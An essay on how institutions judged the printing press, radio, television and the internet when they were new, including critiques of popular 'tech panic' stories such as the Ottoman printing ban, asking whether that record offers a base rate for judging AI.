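# How institutions judged the printing press, radio, television and the internet when new, and whether the record helps in judging AI

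## What would count as a base rate of early judgments?

Churches, governments and professional bodies have usually passed judgment on a new communications medium within a few decades of its arrival. Popes and bishops made rules for printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Later, governments licensed radio stations, legislators held hearings on television, and professional associations gave advice about the internet. Historians and economists can now measure some of what these media did, so we can compare the early judgments with the outcomes and count how often they were right. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because people on both sides of the debate about it already cite this history, mostly without such a count.

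A popular argument is that past alarms about technology came to nothing and that alarm about AI will too. Techdirt's *New Book Highlights How Technology Isn't Killing Society*, a blog post about a book by the journalist Nick Bilton, sums up the idea: "The techno-apocalypse never comes." The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank in Washington, applied it to generative AI. It describes a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which fear rises, peaks and fades as the public gets used to a technology, with the printing press as one example. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* starts with a Venetian monk who campaigned against printing in the 1470s and predicts that the economic backlash against AI will be "noisy, full of drama and ultimately fruitless".

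Other writers draw the opposite lesson, that alarm is wise because earlier media did upset whole societies. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues this in *Nexus*, using the example of the European witch hunts. According to Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, he says the new presses fed the hysteria of about 1500 to 1700 by flooding Europe with material about a vast Satanic conspiracy. *AI futures* (2026) uses the same example to dispute the common belief that more information cures bad information. The same history also supports a calmer reading. Wheeler, in *With new technology challenges, remember we've been here before*, agrees that printing helped bring on the Reformation and that the railway destroyed an agrarian way of life, but sees this as a reason not to think the internet's disruptions are unique.

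No side provides a denominator, the total number of early judgments from which its examples come. Bilton cites predictions that look silly now, and Harari cites a single catastrophe. Learning how often early judgments hold up requires collecting them without regard to how they turned out, including sober predictions as well as silly ones, and both welcomes and warnings.

### Base rates and reference classes

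A base rate is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class, and is used as a starting estimate for a new case. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) gives an example from the book *Superforecasting*. To guess whether the Renzetti family owns a pet, someone should start with the share of American households that own one, about 62 per cent, and then adjust that figure using details about the Renzettis. Forecasters call this taking the outside view, although *Taboo “Outside View”* argues that the phrase now covers so many looser habits of thought that people should drop it and name the method they mean.

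The Renzettis are an American household, but they may also be a family with small children or one living in a rented flat, and each of these groups has its own rate of pet ownership. This is the reference class problem. A case belongs to many classes with different rates, and nothing about the case itself determines which class is the right one. The philosopher Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this troubles all the main interpretations of probability, not just the one that equates probability with frequency.

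Working forecasters also struggle to choose a reference class. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a superforecaster, tries to estimate how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live. Male life expectancy in North Korea is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. A better class might be dictators, or dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Qaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear programme, but the second class has only one member. A narrower class is more like the case being judged but contains fewer examples.

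A warning about AI could be classed with official warnings about new media, with warnings about any new technology, or with specific predictions of disaster. The economist Bryan Caplan says in the Econlib post that almost all predictions of this last kind fail, but he gives no count. Harari would apparently accept none of these classes. Fortune (2023) reports him telling a London audience that AI is "fundamentally different from anything we've seen in history", the printing press included. That fits poorly with his use of the witch hunts, though he could reply that a stronger medium is more reason to worry. A base rate drawn from four media is only a starting estimate, and how much weight it deserves depends on how much AI resembles them.

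### What a scorer can score

Nobody can score the statement "printing is dangerous" as right or wrong. Techdirt lists the fear that Gutenberg's press would destroy the clergy and the state among the obvious blunders of the past. Two readers commented that this fear had come true, and one of them cited the political power lost by the Church and autocratic rulers. Both views are defensible because the prediction doesn't specify how much loss would count as destruction. The clergy still exist, but they lost most of their old privileges in the towns that turned Protestant.

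"Printing will spread heresy" is a better candidate for scoring because the Church had a working definition of heresy, and a historian can check whether printers produced heretical books, whether people bought them, and whether towns with presses took up the new doctrines more often than towns without. The unit to score is the claim, meaning one checkable statement about what a medium will do. A single decree may contain several claims.

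Modern forecasting tournaments are stricter still. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the example of a 15 per cent chance that a war between North and South Korea will kill more than 1,000 people in the next ten years. That forecast states the event, the deadline and the threshold. Popes and broadcasting committees did not write like that, so whoever scores their judgments has to choose a deadline and threshold already knowing the outcome, and can unconsciously choose ones that favour a preferred answer. Scorers can partly guard against this by reading the words as their writers meant them and by giving no verdict where the wording would fit any outcome.

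To count, a judgment must also be institutional, meaning a statement or measure that a church, a government or a professional body issued in its own name. Filippo de Strata, the Venetian monk in Transformer's story, was a scribe with a living to protect, and he spoke for himself. He petitioned the Doge, Venice's head of state, who ignored him, so a history that presents the monk's view as Venice's reaction to printing gets that reaction backwards.

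Institutional judgments come in three kinds. An alarm is a judgment that the medium's harms call for prohibition or restraint. An embrace is a judgment that the medium is good, which institutions usually show by adopting or funding it. Conditional acceptance, which falls between the two, is a judgment that the medium is good but that someone must supervise its use. For example, the papal bull of 1515 praised printing but required approval before publication. A licensing rule may express alarm or conditional acceptance, so one has to look at the reasons given for it to tell which.

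Institutions that welcomed a new technology were also making predictions about it, and the popular arguments leave those predictions out. According to RSNA Daily Bulletin, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci told an audience of radiologists that the Catholic Church expected printing to produce more Latin Bibles and sell more indulgences, but got the Reformation. If she is right, the Church's main mistake about printing was optimism, and a count of only the alarms would miss it.

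Each claim then gets one of four verdicts. It is borne out if the effect came about roughly as described and the medium had a real part in it. It is partly borne out if the effect was much smaller or later than predicted, or appeared only in some places or among some people. It is not borne out if the effect is absent from evidence good enough to have shown it. For example, attendance figures could refute an 1876 prediction, which Techdirt attributes to the *New York Times*, that the telephone would "empty the concert-halls and the churches". A claim is untestable if no such evidence exists or its wording is too loose. Counting untestable claims as failures would make the early judges look worse than they were.

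### Prediction, harm and remedy

A verdict covers only whether the predicted effect occurred. Whether the effect was bad, by whose values, and whether the proposed remedy worked are separate questions, which popular histories tend to confuse. De Strata complained that printers sold salacious books at prices anyone could afford, and that young girls were learning sin from Ovid. Transformer counts him among the losers because Venice did not ban the press and girls could go on reading Ovid. But that means he was right about the effect, though most people today would disagree with him about whether it was a harm. Nobody tried the ban, so the record doesn't show whether it would have worked.

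The same separation applies to heresy. Protestants saw what Rome called heresy as the recovery of the Gospel, and *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) quotes Martin Luther calling the press "God's highest and ultimate gift of grace". A Catholic and a Lutheran should agree on whether printing spread these doctrines, as predicted, even though they would disagree about whether that was good.

Remedies also make early judgments harder to score. If an institution warns of a harm and then imposes a restraint that prevents it, the warning looks false. The warning should count as untestable unless a comparable place went without the restraint.

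### When a judgment is early

A statement made after the effect is visible is not a forecast. For each medium there is therefore an early window, which begins about when the public first got hold of the medium and ends when its main effects had become hard to miss or the medium itself had changed. The dates for printing come from Rubin and from the economist Dittmar, in *Information technology and economic change*, and those for the growth of American television from Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Does Television Rot Your Brain?*

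| Medium | Beginnings | Early window | Why the window ends there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Gutenberg's press in Mainz, about 1450; his Bible on sale by 1455; presses in 205 cities by 1500 | 1450–1517 | Luther's Ninety-five Theses appeared in October 1517, and printed copies soon followed |
| Radio | Regular public broadcasting from 1920 | 1920–1939 | War began in Europe, after years in which governments had used radio for propaganda |
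| Television | Full commercial licences in the United States from July 1941; more than 100 new licences in 1946–48; signals within reach of half the population by 1950 | 1946–1972 | A committee advising the US Surgeon General reported on research into televised violence |
| Internet | The World Wide Web free for anyone to use, and a popular graphical browser, from 1993 | 1993–2005 | Mass social networks and smartphones then changed what people did online |

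These limits are open to dispute. According to Fair Observer, worry about radio continued into the 1940s. The windows are also very unequal, at 67 years for printing and 12 for the internet. A churchman writing about printing in 1515 had two generations of experience to draw on, much more than any official writing about the web in 1995.

To count, a judgment made inside the window must also be a forecast. Small surveys cited by Gentzkow and Shapiro found that American schoolchildren were already watching about three hours of television a day in 1948. An official who said in 1960 that children would watch a lot of television was therefore reporting what was already happening, while one who said that the viewing would lower their test scores years later was forecasting. De Strata fails this test as well, because he was describing books already on sale.

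### Measuring the effects afterwards

If a bishop predicts that printing will spread heresy, and heresy spreads, the press may still have had nothing to do with it. People in large, literate towns free of princely rule may have wanted both printers and reformers, as Rubin points out, and might have turned Protestant without the press. Researchers can't observe the sixteenth century without printing, so they look for a natural experiment, which compares places or people that received a medium at different times for reasons unrelated to the outcome studied.

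The uneven spread of American television makes it possible to test whether early viewing damages the mind. The government stopped issuing new station licences from September 1948 until April 1952. Seattle had a station in 1948, but Denver did not get one until 1952. A child born in 1947 could watch from the age of one in Seattle, but generally not until five in Denver. Slate explains that if early viewing does damage the mind, Denver's pupils should have done better than Seattle's in the tests of 1965. The two cities differ in other ways, so Gentzkow and Shapiro compare older and younger pupils within the same area. Gentzkow (2006) concedes in *Television and Voter Turnout* that the order in which cities got television was far from random, but the Second World War and the licence freeze shifted the dates for reasons that had nothing to do with the viewers.

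Often the accident of history only nudges people towards the thing whose effect is in question. Researchers call such a nudge an instrumental variable. Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) explains it with a study of schooling. American men born in the 1930s earned about 7 per cent more for each additional year of education, but perhaps the ones who stayed on were abler to begin with. Children born in the same calendar year start school on the same date and may leave when they turn 16 or 17, so those with early birthdays can leave with less schooling, and nobody chooses a birthday. The economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger compared people born in the first and last quarters of the year and put the effect of an extra year at 9 per cent. In its simplest form the calculation is a division:

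effect of one unit of exposure = difference in outcome between the groups ÷ difference in exposure between the groups

To use invented round numbers, if people born late in the year had a tenth of a year more schooling and earned 0.9 per cent more, a full year of schooling would raise earnings by 9 per cent.

For printing, the usual instrument is a city's distance from Gutenberg's Mainz. The reasoning is that printers carried the craft outward from Mainz, so nearer cities were more likely to get an early press, and that distance from Mainz did not otherwise affect how a city developed.

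That reasoning depends mostly on its last part, which no test can fully confirm. Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, even doubts that presses and ideas spread outward in rings. Her simulations show that distance from a chosen point often looks statistically significant even when the real spread had a different centre, several centres or none.

Even a sound instrument measures an effect only for the people whose behaviour it changed. The schooling estimate applies to pupils who left because their birthday allowed it, not to those who would have gone to university regardless of the law. Comparisons between places also miss any effect a medium had on all of them alike. Dittmar notes that economists have struggled to find any effect of printing in measures of overall productivity or income per head, although cities with early presses grew much faster than similar cities without them.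 Claims about a town or an age group are therefore easier to score than claims about all Christendom or a whole nation, which churches and governments were more inclined to make.

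## Which famous stories of past alarm are true?

Before counting the early judgments in popular lists of technology panics, someone has to check that the events happened. The usual versions of three of the best-known stories are poorly supported: the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing, a Swiss scholar's warning about too many books, and the panic over a radio play about Martians.

### The Ottoman ban on printing

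Politicians already use the story that the Ottomans banned printing to argue about AI. In Fortune (2023), the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said of his region, "We overregulated a technology, which was the printing press," and added that the Middle East banned it for 200 years. In the usual version, Sultan Bayezid II forbade printing in the 1480s on pain of death, and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. *Sultan Bayezid II Prohibits Turks from Printing*, an entry in the online timeline History of Information, dates the first decree to 1484, while other writers give 1483 or 1485.

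Blair (2023), who taught the historian Kathryn Schwartz at Harvard, recalls that Schwartz had seen many Ottoman decrees but never the one said to ban printing. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the citations for the ban back to André Thevet, a French friar. He mentioned two decrees in a chapter on Gutenberg in 1584, about a century after the first was supposedly issued, and cited no document. According to Blair, Thevet had travelled in the Near East but knew no Arabic, and the real author of one of his travel books sued him for not giving credit.

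Schwartz found two real sultans' decrees about printing, and neither is a ban. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two Italian merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, because people had been seizing their stock. The other decree, from 1727, licensed the first Turkish press. Leber, in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, adds that Bayezid received a printed geography book from Florence in 1483, the same year that, according to Thevet, he threatened readers of printed books with death. She also notes that Jewish refugees opened a press in Istanbul in 1493. That is weaker evidence against the story, since in most versions the ban covered only Turks or the Arabic script.

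The decrees' absence from the Ottoman archives is weak evidence that they were never issued. A Turkish scholar pointed out in 1916 that the archives hold no edicts from before 1553, so decrees of 1485 and 1515 would be missing either way. The main reason to doubt them is that Thevet is an unreliable witness.

Other European visitors disagreed with one another. The English diplomat Paul Rycaut wrote in the seventeenth century that the Turks "absolutely prohibited" printing. Count Marsigli, who knew the language and had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war, disputed this common belief. He wrote that there was no prohibition and that the Turks wanted to protect the living of their many copyists. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009), a blog post that collects many of these texts, also quotes the sixteenth-century French traveller Nicolas de Nicolay, who reported that Jewish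 printers in the empire could print in Hebrew, Greek and Latin but not in Turkish or Arabic. That may have been a rule for non-Muslims only. Pearse concludes that there was a ban in practice, whatever its legal form.

The decree of 1727 is better documented because its text survives. In it, Sultan Ahmed III gave İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert from Transylvania, and his partner permission to print. The sultan laments the books lost in the Mongol invasions and the fall of Muslim Spain, and complains of careless copying since. He compares printing to minting coins and promises that the technique will be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden". Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, counts as many as ten benefits of printing listed in the decree. The empire's chief religious jurist approved, on condition that educated men checked the proofs, and the sultan appointed four senior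 clerics to do so. The licence excluded books on religious law, commentary on the Koran, the traditions of the Prophet and theology.

The decree accepted printing warmly but with conditions. Some of that warmth came from an essay in praise of printing that Müteferrika, the applicant, had submitted. He reprinted the decree in his first book, and Schwartz concluded that he used it to promote his press.

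### Why did the Ottomans print so late?

The delay is real even without the two decrees, since Müteferrika's first book came out in 1729, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) concedes that nobody has authenticated the ban but argues that "some type of severe restriction" was in place. It cites the decree's language about unveiling and the lack of any Arabic-script books from presses inside the empire before the eighteenth century. Jewish and Armenian printers were working in Istanbul, so the skills were available.

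Their explanation is that printing threatened the sultan's income. Clerics taught the public that he had a right to rule and to collect taxes, and their authority depended on passing on knowledge in person, from teacher to pupil. Cheap books would make the empire richer but weaken the clerics, and then people would pay less of what they owed. The economists write the ruler's revenue as:

revenue = β₀S₀ × θe^(γθ)

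S₀ is the wealth available to tax without the new technology, and β₀ reflects the share the ruler can collect. θ measures how productively society uses the technology, from 1 for no use up to some maximum. γ is the technology's effect on the ruler's legitimacy, and is negative if the technology undermines it. Suppose the maximum θ is 2. If γ is −0.4, revenue rises with θ all the way to the maximum, and the ruler allows every use. If γ is −0.8, revenue peaks when θ is 1.25, so he permits some uses and forbids the rest. If γ is −1.2, revenue falls as soon as θ rises above 1, and he suppresses the technology.

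The model explains several facts that a general Muslim hostility to novelty would not. The Ottomans took up firearms within decades, and firearms made taxes easier to collect. European kings already depended less on the Church before Gutenberg was born, so they had less to lose from printing. By the eighteenth century the Ottoman clergy had lost prestige and local notables had gained it, which made a press less dangerous to the sultan.

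But a model of why a sultan would restrict printing can't show that one did. Coşgel and colleagues first describe a restriction as probable but soon treat a ban as fact, and they judge the size of γ from the history of the clergy instead of measuring it. The lack of Arabic-script books is also weak evidence of a restriction, because the restriction is meant to explain that lack.

The main rival explanation is that few Ottoman Muslims wanted printed books. Leber thinks imports could meet the demand. The low output after 1727 fits this view. By Ayalon's count, Istanbul's Turkish presses printed 24 books, about 13,000 copies in all, between then and 1800, whereas Europe had produced some 30,000 titles by 1500. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* attributes the closure of Müteferrika's press soon after his death to low sales. However, his licence had excluded most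 religious books, which the city's Jewish and Armenian presses mainly printed, so we can't infer from poor sales of dictionaries and histories how a printed Koran would have sold.

The evidence about the clerics is also hard to use. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that religious scholars and calligraphers helped to run the presses and edit the books, which is hard to reconcile with the old picture of bigoted opposition. But its evidence comes from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when the economists' theory also predicts that resistance would have faded. There is very little evidence from the sixteenth century. The state may even have used printing before 1727. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (Sabev, 2025) describes tax receipts in Arabic script from the 1690s, printed from carved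 blocks, though forgers may have made them.

The decrees of the 1480s and 1515 shouldn't be counted as early alarms, because there is no good evidence that the sultans issued them. Nor should the decree of 1727, which came 210 years after the early window for printing ended. Al Olama's lesson about over-regulation holds only if a restriction held back readers who wanted printed books, and historians haven't established that the restriction existed or that readers wanted the books.

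### Conrad Gessner's harmful abundance

In 2010 the psychologist Vaughan Bell published a history of media scares, which was reprinted in Infostory's *A history of media technology scares, from the printing press to Facebook* (2016). Bell begins with Conrad Gessner, a Swiss scholar who died in 1565. He suggests that Gessner may have been the first to raise the alarm about information overload, and says Gessner warned that the abundance of information was "confusing and harmful" to the mind.

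Gessner did complain of a "confusing and harmful abundance of books." Blair (2003), in *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700*, traces the phrase to the preface of his *Bibliotheca universalis* of 1545, where he called on kings, princes and the learned to solve the problem. But the book was a catalogue of all known books, so the complaint also gave readers a reason to buy it.

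Vincent of Beauvais had made much the same complaint in 1255, two centuries before printing, when he blamed "the multitude of books, the shortness of time and the slipperiness of memory". He too was introducing a remedy, a four-volume compendium of extracts. Scholars with this complaint tended to respond by producing more books, often very large ones.

Gessner added to his pay as Zurich's city physician by publishing, and he used print to ask readers across Europe for contributions to his research. Blair (2017), in *The 2016 Josephine Waters Bennett Lecture*, says that he "hailed printing", along with libraries, as crucial for passing learning on to the distant future. If his view has to be classified, it is closer to an embrace than to an alarm. But it doesn't belong in the count, because he spoke only for himself, wrote after 1517, and was discussing books that already existed.

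Adrien Baillet, a French scholar whom Blair also quotes, provides a better example of a bad forecast about books. He warned in 1685 that the growing number of books could reduce the following centuries to a barbarism like the one after the fall of Rome. But he added that readers could prevent this by sorting the useful books from the useless, and he was selling a nine-volume guide to help them do it.

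### The Martian panic of 1938

On 30 October 1938 the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion partly as news bulletins. The next day, newspapers reported mass panic. The psychologist Hadley Cantril later estimated that 6 million people heard the programme and that it frightened or excited 1.2 million of them.

The audience was probably much smaller than Cantril estimated. The Hooper ratings service, which telephoned homes while programmes were on the air, found about 2 per cent of households listening to Welles. Even if everyone in those households was listening, that would be about 2.6 million people in a country of roughly 130 million, less than half of Cantril's figure. Hooper's method missed homes without telephones. Cantril's estimate relied partly on a poll taken weeks later, when people who had only read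 about the broadcast could have come to believe they had heard it. Neither number is exact, but the Hooper rating was taken before headlines could affect people's answers.

Even by Cantril's figures, the broadcast frightened or excited fewer than one American in a hundred, and being frightened or excited is much milder than fleeing into the street. Some people were certainly scared, but newspapers were losing advertising to radio, which gave them a motive to make it look irresponsible.

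The episode was an audience's reaction to one play, so it doesn't show whether institutions judged radio well. Lists of panics still include it as if it were a judgment on radio. The listeners who took the play for news had, if anything, too much trust in the medium.

### How lists of panics bias a base rate

A mistake in one story matters less than how compilers choose their stories. Suppose that institutions issued 40 alarms about new media, and that 16 proved right and 24 wrong. Someone collecting foolish predictions will print only the 24, so readers see a failure rate of 100 per cent when the true rate was 60 per cent. The list would be the same if another 200 alarms had proved right.

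The lists also leave out institutions' welcomes of new media. Suppose the same institutions issued 40 alarms, 24 of them mistaken, and 60 welcomes, 30 of them mistaken. A forecaster would want to compare those error rates before deciding that fear is the worse guide, but the lists don't provide the information needed to do so. They include the sultans' doubtful ban but not Murad's protection of the book trade or Ahmed's praise of printing, and Gessner's complaint but not his enthusiasm.

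Compilers of these stories also treat individuals as if they spoke for their society. A lecture slide from Brown University (2005) on "suspicion of technology" cites the poet Alexander Pope on the "deluge of authors" and Henry David Thoreau on the telegraph. It also quotes Archdeacon Frollo, who says that the book will destroy the building. Frollo is a character in *The Hunchback of Notre Dame*, which Victor Hugo set in 1482 but published in 1831, so Hugo wrote about this fear of printing more than three centuries later, knowing how things had turned out. The closest these examples come to an institution's judgment is a few schools that banned pencils with erasers.

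Copying makes one case look like several. Bell's article led to an interview on the radio show On the Media that also opened with Gessner, and reposts spread the example further. Thevet's single sentence came to be accepted as fact in much the same way, and Blair explains that it suited people with different aims. Europeans could use it to argue that the East was inferior, while Ottoman reformers of the nineteenth century used the history of printing to argue for limits on religion.

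Careful writers also repeat unsourced stories. İstanbul Tarihi rejects as unfounded the claims that the sultans banned printing and that 6,000 copyists joined a rebellion in Istanbul in 1730 and destroyed the press. It then reports, without giving a source, that 6,000 scribes and illustrators in Paris revolted against printing as a demonic art.

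## How did churches, rulers and scribes judge the printing press?

The early judgments of printing in Latin Europe, the part of the continent that recognised the pope, survive as texts, while the supposed Ottoman ban does not. In the first decades, a monastery housed a press, bishops ordered books from printers, and cities granted printers privileges. The known controls begin in 1478, and the popes and bishops who imposed them continued to use printers.

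### Monasteries, cities and bishops that welcomed printing

The Church was one of Gutenberg's first customers. According to Bridwell Library's *Beginnings in Mainz*, he probably printed single-sheet indulgences shortly before 1455. An indulgence was a certificate that remitted some of the punishment due for sins. Church officials needed many copies with the same wording, which suited a press.

The first known press outside Germany stood in a Benedictine monastery. Two printers, Conrad Sweynheym and Arnold Pannartz, set it up about 1464 at Subiaco, some 30 miles east of Rome, according to Rylands Collections (2023), a library blog. They printed four works there, beginning with a Latin grammar.

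It is less clear who invited the printers to Subiaco. Kostylo (2008), in *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's monopoly 1469*, names the German cardinal and philosopher Nicholas of Cusa as their patron. The magazine Inside the Vatican also considers Cardinal Juan de Turrecremata, who held the title of abbot at Subiaco, and notes that Cusa died in 1464, the year the printers came. Kawohl, in *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg*, bases the case for Cusa on a dedication that Giovanni Andrea Bussi, Bishop of Aleria, wrote in 1468, four years after Cusa's death. Bussi credited Cusa with having "this holy art" brought to Rome. Cusa did have a motive, because a press could reproduce an approved text exactly, and in 1457 he had made the clergy of his diocese forbid any change to the text of the missal, the book used at Mass. That makes the story plausible, but the only firm fact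 is that the monastery took the printers in.

*The war against printing*, in Engelsberg Ideas, recounts that Bussi welcomed the press and thought even the poorest could now build a library. The Franciscan friar Bernardino da Feltre went further and held that God had shed so much light through print that nobody had an excuse for sin any more. Both men were giving their own opinions, and Bussi had a stake in printing because he edited books for the printers Sweynheym and Pannartz.

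In September 1469 Venice's councillors granted Johannes of Speyer, an immigrant from Mainz, the sole right to print in the city and its territories for five years. This is the first known privilege that a European government gave a printer. The councillors wrote that such an innovation "must be supported and nourished with all our goodwill and resources", and mentioned that he could produce many volumes at a low price.

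The Venetian council welcomed printing by granting Johannes a monopoly, but Kostylo doubts that the councillors foresaw what printing would do. They predicted large numbers of cheap books and offered no opinion on religion or morals. Venice had been granting monopolies to immigrants with useful skills since the fourteenth century. This one would have kept every other printer out, but Johannes died within months and the council let it lapse. At least fifty printers worked in the city between 1469 and 1480.

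Bishops also liked printing because it could give every priest the same text. Each diocese had its own form of service, and the handwritten books were often in poor condition. In 1477 Rudolf of Scherenberg, the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg, first commissioned a printed set of instructions so that priests could correct their manuscripts. It sold badly, and the printer still had 250 copies in 1483. In 1479 Rudolf brought three printers from Strasbourg to produce a new breviary, the book of daily prayers. In its foreword he and his cathedral chapter explained that the old books needed correcting, and gave the work to these three men, "to them alone and to no one else".

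Kawohl thinks Rudolf cared more about uniformity than price. Printed books already cost about half as much as handwritten ones, but the clergy spent some of that saving on checking them. When the diocese of Regensburg had a missal printed in 1485, the proofreaders had not yet grasped that copies from the same type would be identical. They compared every copy with the original and thanked God that, "by a divine miracle as it were", they all matched.

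Rudolf also used print in his role as ruler. In a feud over a dead nobleman's estate, he sent messengers to nearby cities to read his printed broadsheets aloud and then post them in public.

The University Library of Bern's *Media change* describes the Church as reticent at first, because it feared that heretical ideas would reach "uneducated and naïve laymen". But the decree it mentions dates from 1485, thirty years after the printed indulgences and twenty after the printing at Subiaco. The earliest judgments from institutions are favourable, although individual clerics may well have worried earlier.

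### Controls on errors, translations and heresy

The earliest known proposal to censor the press was a response to bad editing. In 1470 Niccolò Perotti, Archbishop of Siponto and a classical scholar, read Bussi's new edition of Pliny's *Natural History* and was appalled by its mistakes. He wrote that he had thought printing a great benefit to mankind until he realised that men of little learning could now publish whatever they liked in hundreds of copies. Printing repeated a careless editor's mistakes throughout an edition, whereas a careless scribe had spoiled only one book.

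Perotti wanted the pope to appoint a competent scholar to check texts before anyone printed them in Rome. According to History of Information's *Niccolò Perotti Makes the First Call for Press Censorship*, he had himself in mind for the post. *The First Call for Press Censorship* (Monfasani, 1988) stresses that religion, morals and politics played no part in the proposal. The pope did not adopt it. When Perotti published his own edition of Pliny in 1473, a rival scholar accused him of corrupting the text in 275 places. Perotti was an archbishop, but he was giving his own opinion in a letter, so his proposal doesn't count as an institutional judgment.

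The first official controls on printing came from Cologne. In 1478 the city's government sued to stop the distribution of a printed book that challenged its authority. A year later Pope Sixtus IV gave the University of Cologne power to police almost every part of the book trade. Monfasani notes that the university had asked for this power.

The Archbishop of Mainz, Berthold of Henneberg, issued a much fuller statement on 22 March 1485 and confirmed it the following January. He called printing a "divine art" and was proud that it had begun in his city, but he complained that vain or greedy men were abusing it by translating religious works from Latin into German for the common people. He argued that German was too poor a language for this, so translators would have to invent words or corrupt the sense. He also asked how ignorant men and women could pick out the true meaning of Scripture when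 even scholars disagreed about parts of it.

Berthold therefore forbade anyone to print or sell a German translation, on any subject, unless scholars at Mainz or Erfurt had approved it. Offenders faced excommunication (exclusion from the sacraments), fines and the loss of the books. This was pre-publication licensing, which requires official approval before printing, but it applied only to translations. A letter sent with the Frankfurt copy was broader, asking the city council to have one or two scholars examine all the books on offer at its fair.

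The archbishop objected to a particular use of the press, and he used printers himself. *Decree on the enclosure of women*, an entry in ISTC, the international catalogue of fifteenth-century printing, records a decree he issued eight days before the censorship edict. Peter Schoeffer, Gutenberg's former partner, printed the decree in Mainz. Rudolf of Würzburg then had the edict printed too, and ordered his priests to read it from the pulpit.

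On 17 November 1487 Innocent VIII issued the first papal bull, or formal decree, about printing. In its Latin title, given in ISTC's *Bulla 17 Nov. 1487 "Inter multiplices nostrae sollicitudinis curas"*, the pope declares himself against "the printers of condemned books", wording aimed at some printers and not at the craft. Eucharius Silber printed the bull in Rome. Innocent had issued another bull, about indulgences, six days earlier, and Panzanelli's *ICo 1919* attributes its printing to Schoeffer.

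History of Information dates the Inquisition's censorship of books before publication from Innocent's bull. If so, the bull was not very effective, because two later popes reissued the order. Alexander VI did so in 1501, in a bull that opens with the same words as Innocent's. History of Information's *Pope Alexander VI Confirms & Expands Censorship* quotes his reasoning that printing could be of great service when it spread "useful and tested books", but could cause serious evils if it spread pernicious ones. His bull required printers in the German provinces of Cologne, Mainz, Trier and Magdeburg to get their archbishop's approval. The archbishops had to give it free of charge and judge only whether a book contradicted the faith. Alexander promised local authorities half of the fines to encourage them to enforce the rule.

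### Leo X's bull of 4 May 1515

Leo X extended licensing from particular provinces to the whole Church. His bull is the longest official judgment of printing from this period, and nearly half of it is about the benefits and purpose of printing. The full text is in the Fifth Lateran Council's *On printing books*.

Leo began with printing's benefits to learning. He wrote that printing had reached perfection in his own time "with God's assistance" and had brought many benefits, because people could now own many books at small expense. He expected this to produce Catholics competent in all kinds of languages, whom the Church could send to instruct unbelievers and bring them into the faith.

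Leo then turns to complaints that had reached Rome from many people. They said some printers were selling books that contained errors against the faith and attacks on prominent people. Some of these books were translations into Latin from Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Chaldean, while others had first appeared in Latin or a vernacular language. Leo says readers were falling into error in both belief and conduct. He says the books had often caused scandal, "as experience has taught", and his only forecast here is a daily fear of greater scandals to come.

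Leo's rule applied everywhere and for ever. Nobody could print "any book or other writing of whatever kind" until examiners had read it and signed an approval. In Rome the examiners were the pope's vicar and his official theologian, the master of the sacred palace. Elsewhere they were the local inquisitor and either the bishop or an expert he appointed. Leo mentions translations only in his list of complaints, not in the rule itself, though the historian Rudolf Hirsch describes the rule as one about translations in a passage reproduced in History of Information's *Pope Leo X Decrees the Most Stringent Papal Censorship Before the Reformation*. Hirsch may still be right in suggesting that the bull was prompted by the dispute over Johannes Reuchlin, a German scholar who had opposed the destruction of Jewish books.

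A printer who ignored the rule would have his books seized and publicly burnt, pay 100 ducats towards the building of St Peter's, stop printing for a year and be excommunicated. If he persisted, he faced every other penalty the law allowed. Kostylo gives figures from Venice for comparison. A typesetter there might earn 50 or 60 ducats a year, so the fine came to nearly two years' wages. For a large book, though, losing the copies would have cost the printer more than the fine. Paper and labour for 930 copies of a Bible printed in Venice in 1478 came to some 450 to 500 ducats.

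Despite these penalties, the bull accepted printing on certain conditions. History of Information calls it the most stringent censorship decree before the Reformation, but Leo's stated aim was to stop "a healthy discovery" from being misused, and he wanted the trade to go ahead "with greater satisfaction" under closer supervision. He also required the examiners to give their approval freely and without delay, on pain of excommunication. He would have had no reason to hurry them if he had wanted less printing.

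Leo's praise of printing seems to have been more than a formula. Perotti, Berthold and Alexander had all complimented the art before proposing to restrict it, but Leo was more specific about what the Church stood to gain. The council's treatment of preaching also suggests he meant it. At its next session, the Fifth Lateran Council decreed that nobody could preach until his superior had examined him and found him fit, because some preachers were spreading false prophecies and attacking bishops. In the same decree, the council called preaching necessary to the Church, so it evidently did not regard prior examination as a sign of hostility to a medium.

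Leo's officials had the bull itself printed in Rome in 1515. The Morgan Library's copy of *Bulla super impressione librorum* has a mistake on its first page, which someone corrected by pasting a slip of paper over it.

### Objections from scribes and scholars

The people who made books by hand had the most to lose from printing. On 12 May 1472, Genoa's scribes and illuminators together asked the city council to restrain "strangers who print volumes". According to History of Information's *Scribes in Genoa Attempt to Block Competition from Printers*, they wanted to stop German printers from producing breviaries, missals, books of hours and grammars. The workshop of Bartolomeo Lupoto, a local bookseller, specialised in all of these. He later sold printed books as well and had some of them decorated by hand.

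The Genoese petition, though narrow, is the closest thing in these years to an alarm from a professional body. The petitioners wanted to keep their most dependable products and gave no view on whether printing was good for readers.

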